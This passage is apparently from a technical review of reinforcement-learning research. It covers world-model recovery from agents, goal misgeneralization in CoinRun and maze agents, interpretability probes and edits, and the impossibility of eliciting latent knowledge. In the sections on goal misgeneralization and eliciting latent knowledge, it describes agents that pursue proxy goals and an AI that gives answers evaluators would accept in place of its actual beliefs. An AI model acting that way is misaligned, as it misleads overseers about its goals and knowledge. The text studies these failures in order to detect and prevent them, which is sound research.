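For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.24 when n = 11 and 0.075 when n = 101. Agents that can handle longer sequences of subgoals must therefore have learned more accurate dynamics.

The proof relies on bets the agent makes. Suppose a door opens with some unknown probability when pushed. The agent's goal is to push it ten times and correctly predict whether it will open at most r times or more than r times. The agent's first action commits it to one of these predictions. An observer repeats the test with different values of r and notes where the agent's choice switches.

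If the door opens 70% of the time, the chance of at most six openings is 35% and the chance of at most seven is 62%, so a perfect agent switches at r = 7. The observer can infer from the switch alone that the probability lies between about 0.64 and 0.74. More pushes narrow this range. The range is wider for a less competent agent, which may switch too early or too late.

In this theorem, a model is "recoverable" if an observer can reconstruct the transition probabilities by querying the agent with different goals, without looking inside it. The observer recovers the real dynamics, unless the agent is competent only by the standards of its own mistaken model. In that case, the same procedure recovers the mistaken model.

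Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version on agents in a random environment with 20 states. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the third premise, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to environments that agents can't fully observe and to agents that act partly at random. It also reduces the number of goals an agent must be able to achieve. For such random agents, δ has to be below one half, because otherwise an agent could toss a coin to choose between the two predictions in the door example. It would succeed half the time, which is at least half as good as the best choice, without knowing anything about the door.

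### Recovering dynamics from Q-values

The bets in the proof are unlike the goals on which people usually train agents. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, start from ordinary Q-values for several reward functions. For an agent trained on a set of goals g, with rewards that depend on the state reached, the Bellman equation is

Q(s, a, g) = average over next states s′ of [ r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g) ]

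The new method, P-learning, keeps the Q-values, policy and rewards fixed and searches for the transition probabilities that best satisfy the Bellman equation.

In a maze with a single rewarded cell, the Q-value of a step shows how far from the goal the step leads, but not which of several equally distant cells it reaches. The single-goal DQN in the earlier maze experiments could therefore have perfect Q-values that don't determine the maze's layout. Adding a second goal elsewhere can distinguish cells that are equally far from the first.

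Letcher and colleagues proved that in a finite, deterministic environment, one goal is enough for almost any reward function, because nearly all of them give every state a different number inside the brackets. The single rewarded cell is an exception. They also proved that if actions have random results, there must in general be as many goals as states, because each goal supplies one equation and each possible next state is an unknown. Using several discount factors or policies with a single reward function can't generally replace the missing goals.

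In practice, fewer goals can be enough. One agent learned to move a simulated two-jointed arm to four fingertip positions. Its Q-values were inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the recovered model's error was only 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside that model were nearly optimal at new goals, such as reaching a given joint speed, although the agent had been rewarded only for reaching positions.

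The model's accuracy is less surprising than it looks, because P-learning relies only on Q-learning's estimates being consistent with the real dynamics. Q-learning fits those estimates to transitions that really happened, so they can be consistent even where they are wrong about future reward.

In MountainCar, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, one agent was trained on positions and another on velocities. Their recovered models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the real dynamics. Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models. But the extraction method or the network design could also have produced the shared error. The arm results are better evidence that the model depends on what the agent has learned, because agents that earned more reward also had more accurate recovered models (a rank correlation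 of −0.98 between reward and model error).

The method needs Q-values and fully observed states, and the researchers have not tested it in very large environments. Still, the method makes it more plausible that value networks themselves hold predictive information, as Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest for agents whose explicit world models are poor. But those agents trained on one reward at a time, which may not be enough to determine the environment's dynamics.

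### Recoverable is not the same as represented

Both methods combine an agent's answers to many questions. Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent's activations must encode a world model, because its choices are a function of its activations. This is true of the activations for all goals taken together, but the activations for any single goal only need to determine the next action. A table listing a good action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem, yet it would have no internal distances between states. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether a network places states with similar futures close together. Richens and colleagues also acknowledge that it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

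The theorem doesn't apply to narrow agents. Richens and colleagues proved that we can infer nothing definite about the transition probabilities from even a perfect policy for goals that concern only the next step. An agent that plays a single Atari game may look much further ahead, but it has only one goal, so the theorem doesn't imply that it has learned the game's full dynamics. Even a general agent may not have learned rare transitions, because the error bound allows large relative errors when P is small.

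For agents that do meet the premises, the model that can be recovered from them differs from what bisimulation would preserve. Suppose the household robot could reliably carry out any sequence of instructions, including ones about the vase. Its choices would then have to reflect how likely each action is to break the vase, even if its original reward did not depend on whether the vase was broken.

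## Does tracking consequences protect an agent from pursuing the wrong goal?

An accurate model of what each action leads to doesn't determine which outcome an agent will pursue. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward, because it seems to be optimising a reward other than the intended one.

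Pursuing the wrong goal is different from losing competence. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in one agent, which must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. In training, a partner visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's picture vertically, the agent got stuck near the top of the map, which is a loss of competence. When they instead gave it a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent still navigated skilfully around the obstacles, but it followed the partner rather than visiting the spheres in the right order. It collected one penalty after another, even though the penalties were among its inputs.

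Langosco and colleagues make "appears to optimise" precise by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. They calculate how probable the path is on average for agents that each seek some reward, and how probable it is for fixed policies that need not seek anything. If the reward-seeking explanation fits better and the agent gets little reward, the failure is goal misgeneralization. In a small grid world, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a policy that got stuck after starting somewhere new.

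The calculation is impractical for large tasks, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the definition doesn't specify what counts as low reward. Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would make it succeed. Both definitions describe behaviour, so an agent can meet them without representing a goal internally.

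### The coin at the end of the level

In the Procgen game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on varied levels in which the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and continued competently to the end of the level.

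Shah and colleagues replicated this with a different training algorithm and a network that has memory. In the changed levels, their agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so they probably collected most coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so they may not have ignored it completely.

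Fairly small changes to training prevented most of these failures. Agents did far better when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, and more randomisation helped further. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect it anywhere in the level.

The original agents' actor and critic learned different wrong goals. The critic gave high values to states at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic's value estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall, but the actor kept moving right and went through it all 114 times.

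### Why the training levels leave the goal open

This example uses two reward functions for CoinRun. The coin reward gives 10 points for reaching the coin, and the wall reward gives 10 points for reaching the spot beside the end wall. Under either one, the episode ends when the agent earns the points. In training, the coin is always on that spot.

1. No action can move the coin, so whatever the agent does in a training level, it can only reach states in which both reward functions give the same reward for every action.
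2. The next states are training states too, so the Bellman equation gives the two goals the same values and the same best actions throughout training.
3. The bisimulation distances between these states are equal for the same reason.
4. An encoder that matched those distances perfectly would therefore be equally correct for both goals.

This holds for any training method. Two agents, one trained on the coin reward and the other on the wall reward, would receive identical pictures and rewards and become identical networks if they started with the same weights and made the same random choices.

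The goals differ only in states that never occur in training. Suppose the coin is one step behind the agent and the wall is 20 steps ahead, with a discount factor of 0.9. The state is worth 10 under the coin reward, where the agent should turn back, and about 1.35 under the wall reward, where it should keep going.

The argument applies exactly to the wall reward, but the actor's behaviour fits "move right" better. A reward for every step to the right would produce different values and distances in training than the coin reward does, so an encoder that tracked consequences could tell the two rewards apart. However, the actor can learn to move right without predicting any reward, as long as moving right is usually the best action. Accurate reward prediction therefore doesn't prevent the actor from learning a rule based on something other than reward.

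The encoder might even discard the coin. In training, the distance to the coin and the distance to the spot by the wall are equal, so keeping either one is enough to predict what follows. Bisimulation doesn't require the encoder to keep the coin, because no two training states differ only in the coin's position. If the encoder had kept only the wall, the later layers couldn't find a coin elsewhere, and the encoder itself would need more training.

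The behavioural results don't show whether this happens, because a network can encode the coin and still not act on it. To find out what such agents encode, researchers have had to look inside a CoinRun network and a maze network with channels that track a piece of cheese.

A better understanding of the world doesn't determine which goal an agent pursues either. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about question-answering agents that would keep maximising the training objective however the environment changed. A training method that accepts any agent this capable may produce one that gives the answers its evaluators would judge true, rather than the answers it believes. This can happen even if the evaluators make no mistakes during training, because both kinds of answer then earn the same reward, as the two goals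 do in CoinRun.

A learned world model can also repeat the mistake. *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a simple task in which one variable was correlated with reward but did not cause it. When conditions were far from those in training, plain SAC did badly, and an agent that also learned from a model's simulated experience failed catastrophically. Its reward model had treated the misleading variable as a cause, which added to the policy's errors. An agent with a causal model correctly identified that the variable had no influence. In CoinRun, the training data alone could not support such a conclusion, because the coin is always at the wall.

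### When a few levels separate the goals

Varying the layout of the levels doesn't help if the coin stays by the wall. If the coin is somewhere else in even one level, the exact bisimulation metric differs between the two goals, because it doesn't depend on how often a state occurs. But ordinary training minimises an average loss, so rare levels have little influence.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyses this effect. It defines a level as distinguishing if a policy that is ideal for the proxy can lose true reward there. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and can be optimal in all the others. Its average return is then at most α below the best possible. If training may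 stop at any policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at one that pursues the proxy. The theorem does not establish how likely this is.

They also trained agents on three grid worlds where a mouse moves through a maze. The table's last column shows roughly what share of training levels had to be distinguishing before ordinary training produced the intended behaviour.

| Task | True goal | Proxy | Share needed |
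|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the top-left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys | 10% |

There is no single threshold for how much the goal's position must vary during training. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels already helped greatly. In a maze that Langosco and colleagues used, the agent kept heading for the upper right corner even when the cheese's position had varied within a region around that corner during training, and it stopped doing so only when the region was quite large.

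Shah and colleagues report a case in which the training rewards were enough to identify the right goal. Their agent gained reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it, and it could pick up shields that destroyed monsters. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In longer tests, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone, although picking up a shield had never earned a reward. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included time without monsters, did not have this problem. A correct reward model would have predicted that shields were worthless once the monsters had gone, but the policy had achieved enough reward in training without using that information.

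### Habits that make a cue look sufficient

In CoinRun, the researchers created the link between coin and wall. An agent's own behaviour can also create a misleading link. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding.

Their main example is a maze in which the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. The reward is 1 for the right goal, -1 for the wrong one and -0.1 for every step. The signal is visible only at the start, but the agent's input includes its past observations. While the agent still wanders, it has to use the remembered signal to choose a goal. Once it always takes the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, its location is enough to determine the right goal, and the network can ignore the remembered signal.

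To test this, Suau and colleagues added ice that made the agent slip from one path to the other. PPO agents first improved on the icy maze and then got worse as they settled into fixed routes. The researchers also swapped the remembered signal and left the rest of the input unchanged. The swap had a large effect on the agent's action at the end of the upper path after 10,000 training steps, but no effect there by 100,000 steps.

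They explain this by distinguishing two kinds of representation. A Markov representation corresponds to bisimulation and so covers every state and action. A π-Markov representation has to predict rewards and what happens next only for the states and actions that occur under the current policy π. In the maze, location alone is π-Markov once the agent has a fixed route, but it is not Markov.

Exact bisimulation would therefore help in this maze, because it separates states with the same location but different signals. It would not help in CoinRun, where no action separates the coin from the wall. Policy-dependent bisimulation, which DBC and several later methods use, offers less protection. Suau and colleagues warn that grouping states by their similarity under one policy may make an agent fail on other routes through the same environment.

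More varied experience can help. A DQN that stored its last 100,000 steps coped with the ice, but one that stored only 10,000 got worse over time. Taking random actions 10% of the time prevented this decline. PPO also coped when random actions replaced 20% of its own. But random noise was not enough in another task, where the agent had to fetch a key before opening a door.

These are very small environments, but *Breaking Habits* (2025) lists five other studies that report signs of policy confounding. Suau and colleagues describe one in which agents used background clouds or the game's timer as cues for what to do next. *Deep SPI* (2025) connects this problem to the errors that world models make in unfamiliar situations. These errors can lead an agent to replace its policy with a worse one.

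### How appearance decides between proxies

If the consequences in training are compatible with several goals, something else must determine which one the agent pursues. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in mazes of 8 by 8 squares. They used PPO to train agents to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents then trained on a second target, and some saw an additional object that gave no reward. They tested each of the resulting 298 agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

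An agent trained only on red crosses could have earned the same reward by following the colour, the shape or both, so its training didn't determine whether it should prefer a blue cross or a red diamond. Agents still chose consistently. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, and fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. This is good evidence of stable preferences, but not of an explicit goal inside the network.

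Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour, but the result depended on the particular features. The agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. The cross had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest.

Brown and Young then predicted preferences from the training sequence alone. In their model, training on one object raises the value of others according to how similar their features are. If all values start at zero, the value of another object relative to the trained one is

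(φ′ · Mφ) / (φ · Mφ)

where φ lists the features of the trained object, φ′ lists those of the other object, and M is a fitted table of similarities between features. In that table, the entry for cross with itself is 8.88 and the entry for red with itself is 4.52. After training on a red cross, a blue cross therefore gets about 63% of the trained object's value, and a red diamond about 29%. These numbers can't come from differences in consequences, because colour and shape predicted reward equally well. They reflect which features this kind of network learns most readily from the picture.

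Earlier goals also affected the agents' later preferences. The agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more influential and limited what the agent learned about the new goal's other feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross favoured crosses much less than one trained only on the red cross.

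The model predicted the preferred object in 88% of cases when fitted to all the data, or 79% when Brown and Young left out the probability of reaching neither object. With that probability included, a version that used only the last training stage scored 77%, and one that treated both stages as simultaneous scored 87%. Knowing which goals an agent had trained on therefore mattered much more overall than knowing their order.

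This is strong evidence that appearance can determine which goal an agent pursues when the goals had equal rewards in training, but the preference for shape may not hold elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 cases, following colour rather than shape. The results may differ because a thin line is a less noticeable shape than a cross, or because the networks were different. Brown and Young used one network design, one algorithm and one training run per agent, and they did not test value-based agents such as DQNs.

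How often an event occurs, as well as appearance, may influence which goal an agent learns. In their own version of the keys-and-chests task, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The researchers suggest that it learned to collect keys as a proxy for opening chests partly because picking up keys happens more often than opening chests.

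### Searching for levels that expose the wrong goal

If rare levels have too little influence on average reward, one remedy is to make them more common during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this by means of regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best possible return on a level:

regret = best possible return − the policy's return

An adversary, the part of the training program that chooses levels, looks for levels where the agent's regret is high. If a mouse always runs to the corner, its regret is zero when the cheese is there and high when the cheese is elsewhere. The adversary therefore repeats levels with the cheese outside the corner until the mouse learns to follow the cheese. An adversary that looked for low returns instead could get stuck on mazes that no policy can solve, where regret is zero.

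The objective, called minimax regret, is to minimize the agent's worst-case regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of this optimum is also within ε of the best return on any mixture of the available levels, including one with only distinguishing levels. The proof assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in and that the adversary finds the worst levels.

They tested two approximate methods. One stores levels with high estimated regret and replays them, and the other, ACCEL, also edits stored levels to create new ones. In Cheese in the Corner, both methods worked when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, whereas ordinary training needed about 10%. When ACCEL could use the exact best return for each level, it was robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%.

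The exact best return is rarely available in realistic tasks, so the adversary has to estimate it, for example from the highest return the agent has achieved on that level. This failed in Keys and Chests because the agent rarely happened to achieve a high return on distinguishing levels. The adversary therefore underestimated the regret on those levels, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

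The adversary also can only select levels it is able to produce. When no training level was distinguishing, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization only if its edits could create distinguishing levels, for instance by moving the cheese. Finally, the reward must be correct in the unusual levels. The household robot's reward ignores the vase, so breaking the vase adds no regret, and the adversary would not favor levels where the robot breaks it.

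## Can the wrong goal be seen inside the network?

Even if training does not determine which goal an agent learns, researchers might be able to find that goal in the agent's activations. The cheese mazes and CoinRun are good places to try because they already know how the agents misbehave there, so they can check any claim about the network against what the agent does.

### A network that tracks the cheese

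Langosco and colleagues trained a series of maze agents, varying the size of the region near the upper right corner where the cheese could appear. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the agent trained with cheese only in the five-by-five block of squares nearest the corner. Its network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers. When the cheese is elsewhere, this agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the corner.

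They first looked for a pattern in these choices. The mazes have no loops, so each has at most one "decision square", where the route to the cheese and the route to the corner separate. In 5,239 mazes with such a square and with the cheese outside the training region, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would therefore be right in 71.4% of cases. A statistical model using three distances was right in 82.4%:

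- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner;
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The agent was less likely to go to the cheese when any of these distances was large. The distance to the corner mattered most, since accuracy fell to 75.9% without it. Leaving out either of the others lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The effect of the third distance is curious, because only the number of steps should matter to an agent trying to reach the cheese quickly. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby makes the agent more likely to pursue it. The evidence for this is thin, as the effect disappeared in several other agents in the series.

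About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye and found 11 that were active at the cheese's location. They then replaced the activations in these channels with activations from a different maze. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

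A broader measurement, averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, makes the account look weaker. Replacing the 11 channels changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26% when the cheese's location was random and 0.88% when it was the same. The second figure would be zero if the channels affected the agent only through the cheese's location, but most of the effect remained. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. The cheese's location therefore matters specifically in the channels that Mini and colleagues identified, but those channels also carry other information that the agent uses.

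Editing the channels by hand gave more direct evidence. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to a large positive value often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, the researchers took the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct route to a target. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, this average probability per step was 0.647 for edits to channel 55 and 0.695 for edits to all 11 channels. At 0.647 per step, an agent would follow a ten-step route exactly only about 1% of the time, although it might still reach the target by a less direct path.

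The agent was hardest to steer to squares far from its usual route to the corner. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than any of the edits, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese.

In another experiment, the researchers recorded the layer's activations in the same maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from the layer's activations as the agent chose its actions. The agent then often behaved as if the cheese were invisible. Adding the difference did not make it more likely to seek cheese. They also built a vector for the upper right corner by comparing a maze with a version whose path reached further into that corner. Adding this vector drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away.

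Channel 55 marks the cheese even in places where the agent tends to ignore it. When the researchers copied in activations from mazes with cheese in the bottom right corner, the agent still headed for the upper right in most of their examples. Finding a representation of the cheese is therefore not enough to show that cheese is the agent's goal. Cheese was the goal in some mazes and not in others, depending on how the rest of the network used the information.

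### Looking for the failure in one channel

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a project report posted online, looks for that difference in the last convolutional layer of the same network. Its author compared two mazes that differed by one wall, which determined whether the route to the cheese went up or right. Channel 121 was among the channels that changed most. Its activations summed to 36.7 in the first maze and stayed low when the route went another way.

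The author then collected mazes where the agent stood on the decision square and the channel's total was above 30. The table shows how often the cheese lay upwards and how often the agent went up, in 1,000 mazes of each kind.

| Position of the cheese | Cheese is up | Agent goes up |
|---|---|---|
| In the training region | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Elsewhere | 39.1% | 95.1% |

"Go up" describes this channel better than "the cheese is up", though the second label would have been reasonable based on the training mazes alone. In the other mazes, the channel usually pointed along the route to the corner, and the later layers followed it as before. Channel 73 behaved almost identically for "right".

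The author set the channel to zero in 1,000 smaller mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, and the agent found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. This is good evidence that the channel pushes the agent upwards, but weaker evidence that the failure is located there. The agent rarely needs to go up in these mazes, so anything that discouraged it from going up might have helped. The experiment also doesn't explain why the channel becomes active on the way to the corner. The cause must lie in earlier layers, and the author found many other channels that push the agent in particular directions.

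### Blinding an agent to hazards

Researchers have made more precise edits to a CoinRun agent trained on ordinary levels. They used attribution to divide the agent's estimate of a state's value among the activations that contributed to it. In one middle layer, they found directions that responded to coins, to enemies and to buzzsaws, which kill the agent on contact. They then changed the next layer's weights so that the buzzsaw direction no longer affected it, and tested the agent on 10,000 levels.

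Deaths from buzzsaws rose from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%, while deaths from enemies hardly changed. A similar edit for enemies moving left raised the deaths they caused from 0.16% to 4.69%. These results show that the agent used the features and that the researchers had identified what each was for. But the original agent died from buzzsaws in 32.2% of levels when the researchers made them invisible, more than after the first edit, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them.

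The coin is harder to interpret than the buzzsaw, because every level ends with both a coin and a long wall. Suppose the value estimate should rise by two percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add one point for the coin and one for the wall, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall. Both give the right total in every training level, but attribution would make the coin look much more important in the second case.

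Langosco and colleagues' attribution maps for the critic of their CoinRun agent highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. Their comparison of value estimates with and without a coin was more informative, because it separated the coin from the wall.

Variety in training may also affect how easily people can interpret a network. The researchers who edited the CoinRun agent trained other agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two of the researchers rated how understandable each agent's features were. Agents trained on more levels generally had more understandable features, although the raters could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on. The researchers conjecture that networks form understandable features for the aspects of a task that vary in training. If so, a wrong goal is especially hard to see inside the network. The coin's position relative to the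 wall never varies in training, so training does little to make the network represent the two separately.

### What a probe can establish

In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) trained probes on another maze agent to detect whether cheese was on one particular square. The F1 scores were above 99% at most points along the network's main path, including the first convolutional layer. The cheese is visible in the picture, so an early layer needs to compute very little for a probe to detect it. Probes trained on a network that always ran to the corner could easily get the same scores.

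When the researchers removed the entire last convolutional layer, the agent still solved its mazes but took more steps. An agent can therefore often do without part of its network, and only an intervention can show which parts it depends on.

In CoinRun, a probe for the coin must be trained and tested on levels where the coin is not beside the wall, because otherwise a probe that had learned to find the wall would score just as well. The probe's result, combined with interventions, could support one of three conclusions.

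| Conclusion | Evidence for it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The coin is absent from the representation | Linear and nonlinear probes both fail, although the same kinds of probe succeed on earlier layers or on the picture | Later layers cannot pursue the coin, and retraining them alone would not help |
| The coin is present but unused | A probe succeeds, but changing the encoded position affects behaviour no more than random changes do | The coin is not guiding the agent, but later layers could learn to use it |
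| The coin is present and used | Changing the encoded position changes the agent's behaviour in the predicted way | The coin influences the agent, but may not be its goal |

The first conclusion is the hardest to establish, because a failed probe may only mean that the information is in a form the probe can't read. The conclusion also applies only to the layer tested, since a connection that skips that layer could still carry the coin's position. The second conclusion is uncertain for a similar reason. If the network stores the coin's position in several places, changing one of them may have little effect even though the agent uses the others.

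The third conclusion leaves the coin's role open. An agent trained on ordinary levels might use the coin as a landmark for finding the wall, or treat it as an obstacle. To support the claim that the coin is a goal, a researcher would need to change the coin's encoded position and find that the agent moves towards the new position from several directions, even when this takes extra steps. The edits to channel 55 partly meet this standard, since the agent often went to the place the researchers had marked. But the same agent ignores real cheese in many mazes, so even a successful test applies only to the situations it covers.

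### A proposed test with two rewards

A probe tests for a single object, while the bisimulation metric compares states by everything that affects future reward. A further test, proposed here rather than drawn from a published experiment, could place the coin away from the wall, compute the metric once for the coin reward and once for the wall reward, and check which set of distances better matches the network's representation.

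Suppose an agent in a corridor can step left or right, and consider three states with the same amount of space to the agent's left:

- in A, the coin is 2 steps to the right and the wall is 6;
- in B, the coin is 2 steps to the right and the wall is 10;
- in C, the coin is 5 steps to the right and the wall is 6.

The reward is 1 for reaching the coin or 1 for reaching the spot beside the wall, depending on the goal, and the episode ends only when the agent earns it. If the rewarded spot is m steps away in one state and n steps away in another, and m and n differ, the bisimulation distance is

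d = (1 − γ)(γ^(m−1) + γ^(n−1))

The sequence of actions that best separates the two states is to keep going right. One state then gives its reward at step m and the other at step n, and each counts as a difference. With γ = 0.9, the distances are as follows:

| Pair | What differs | Distance under the coin reward | Distance under the wall reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Distance to the wall | 0 | 0.098 |
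| A and C | Distance to the coin | 0.156 | 0 |

The two rewards therefore predict opposite patterns in levels like these.

Once such levels exist, watching what the agent does in them would be simpler than measuring the distances. But a competent agent goes right in all three of these states whichever reward it pursues, so the distances might reveal a difference before its behaviour does. That would be useful if letting the agent act were expensive or dangerous.

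The test can't identify a goal that is missing from its list of candidates. For example, a reward of 1 for every step to the right puts A and B 0.183 apart and leaves A and C at zero. The wall reward produces the same pattern, so an observer who had not thought of "move right" would wrongly conclude that the agent pursues the wall. Levels with a wall that the agent can pass through, like those Langosco and colleagues used, would distinguish the two goals. The model that Brown and Young fitted to training histories could help rank candidates. They also found that training on one feature can change how much an agent values a different one, so the list should not be limited to features of the rewarded object.

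Computing the metric also requires the task's true dynamics. The computation is feasible in a small deterministic maze, where it only requires comparing the rewards that follow from the same actions, but not in full-size CoinRun. CoinRun also ends the level when the agent touches the coin. Under the wall reward, a coin in the middle of a level would therefore act as a trap, and A and C would no longer be at distance zero.

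Even with the right candidates and an exact metric, the result could mislead in several ways:

- **Appearance.** Moving a wall changes many more pixels than moving a coin, so even an untrained network might seem to follow the wall reward. The researcher would have to measure the same pairs before training. It would also help to test two reference agents, one trained with coins in random places and the other rewarded for reaching the wall wherever the coin was.
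- **The type of agent.** An ordinary DQN follows value more closely than bisimulation, though in this example value gives the same pattern. A representation that groups states by best action would put A, B and C together under either reward.
- **Actor and critic.** If they share an encoder, the distances may reflect what the critic has learned, while the actor pursues something else, as it did in CoinRun.
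- **Mixed goals.** The maze agent goes for the cheese in some mazes and for the corner in others. An average over many mazes could match neither reward well, or hide the cases in which the agent fails.
- **Unfamiliar levels.** Training never required the network to arrange these states in any particular way, so its distances may follow neither reward.

A match with the coin reward would also not show that the agent acts on the coin. The researcher could test this by placing the coin behind the agent, copying in activations from a level where the coin is ahead, and seeing whether the agent turns around. If the distances and the intervention supported the same candidate goal, and the reference agents gave the expected results, the evidence for that goal would be fairly strong.

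### What feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee

The proposed test only works if someone can construct levels that separate the goals. For some goals this may be impossible during training, and Friedl and colleagues examine what follows. They study the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about facts that its developers can't observe. Their general result has three premises:

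- The intended goal and another goal have the same optimal policies in every training environment.
- In some other environment, every policy that is best for the second goal is very bad for the intended one.
- Training may produce any agent that acts optimally in the training environments.

Training may therefore produce an agent that pursues the second goal outside the training environments, since such an agent passes every test in training. This proof doesn't establish how likely that is.

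For honesty, the second goal is to give the answers that an evaluator would accept. One example is an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Even if all the labels are right, the two goals later lead to different answers on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer also makes mistakes during training, and the agent can learn to predict them, then under the theorem's conditions every agent that acts optimally gives the evaluator's answers, including the wrong ones.

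Real training produces some successful agents more often than others, as the agents' consistent preferences in Brown and Young's mazes show, though its biases may favour the wrong goal as easily as the right one. Developers may still find training environments that separate the two goals. The impossibility result covers training based only on agents' behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that use the network's internals. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback during training.

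Looking inside the network can still leave the ambiguity in place, because a probe also learns from examples. If its labels come only from levels with the coin beside the wall, they don't determine whether it learns to detect the coin or the wall. People can easily make the same mistake. The meaning of channel 121 seemed clear until someone examined mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The results also assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables. If they don't, it may be unclear what a probe for the coin should look for.

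### Policies that people can read

Another approach is to replace the network that chooses actions with a model people can read. A decision tree selects an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, each on one feature of the observation. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduces SYMPOL, which trains such a tree directly with PPO. The critic is still a neural network, but it is needed only during training.

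One of their tasks, DistShift, is a small grid with lava in a fixed place and the goal always in the top right corner. The agent sees the objects in the squares around it. The trained tree solved the task, but its rules amounted to avoiding lava and keeping an empty square on the agent's left, which made it follow the wall. The researchers could see from these rules that the agent had not learned to look for the goal. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as they expected. They trained a new tree on levels with random positions, and its rules included recognising the goal and walking into it.

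If none of a decision tree's tests refers to an object or to anything that reveals the object's position, the object can't affect the agent's actions. Probes of a neural network usually can't rule out such an effect. In DistShift, reading the tree's rules revealed the shortcut before anyone had built a level that exposed it. Neural networks trained on the same task failed in the same way, but the shortcut was not as obvious from their weights.

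This worked partly because the inputs were already meaningful objects, such as lava or a wall. With raw images, the rules would test the brightness of individual pixels, so even a short list of them would be much harder to interpret. After Marton and colleagues removed redundant branches, their trees had about 50 nodes on average, few enough to read but possibly too few for complex tasks.

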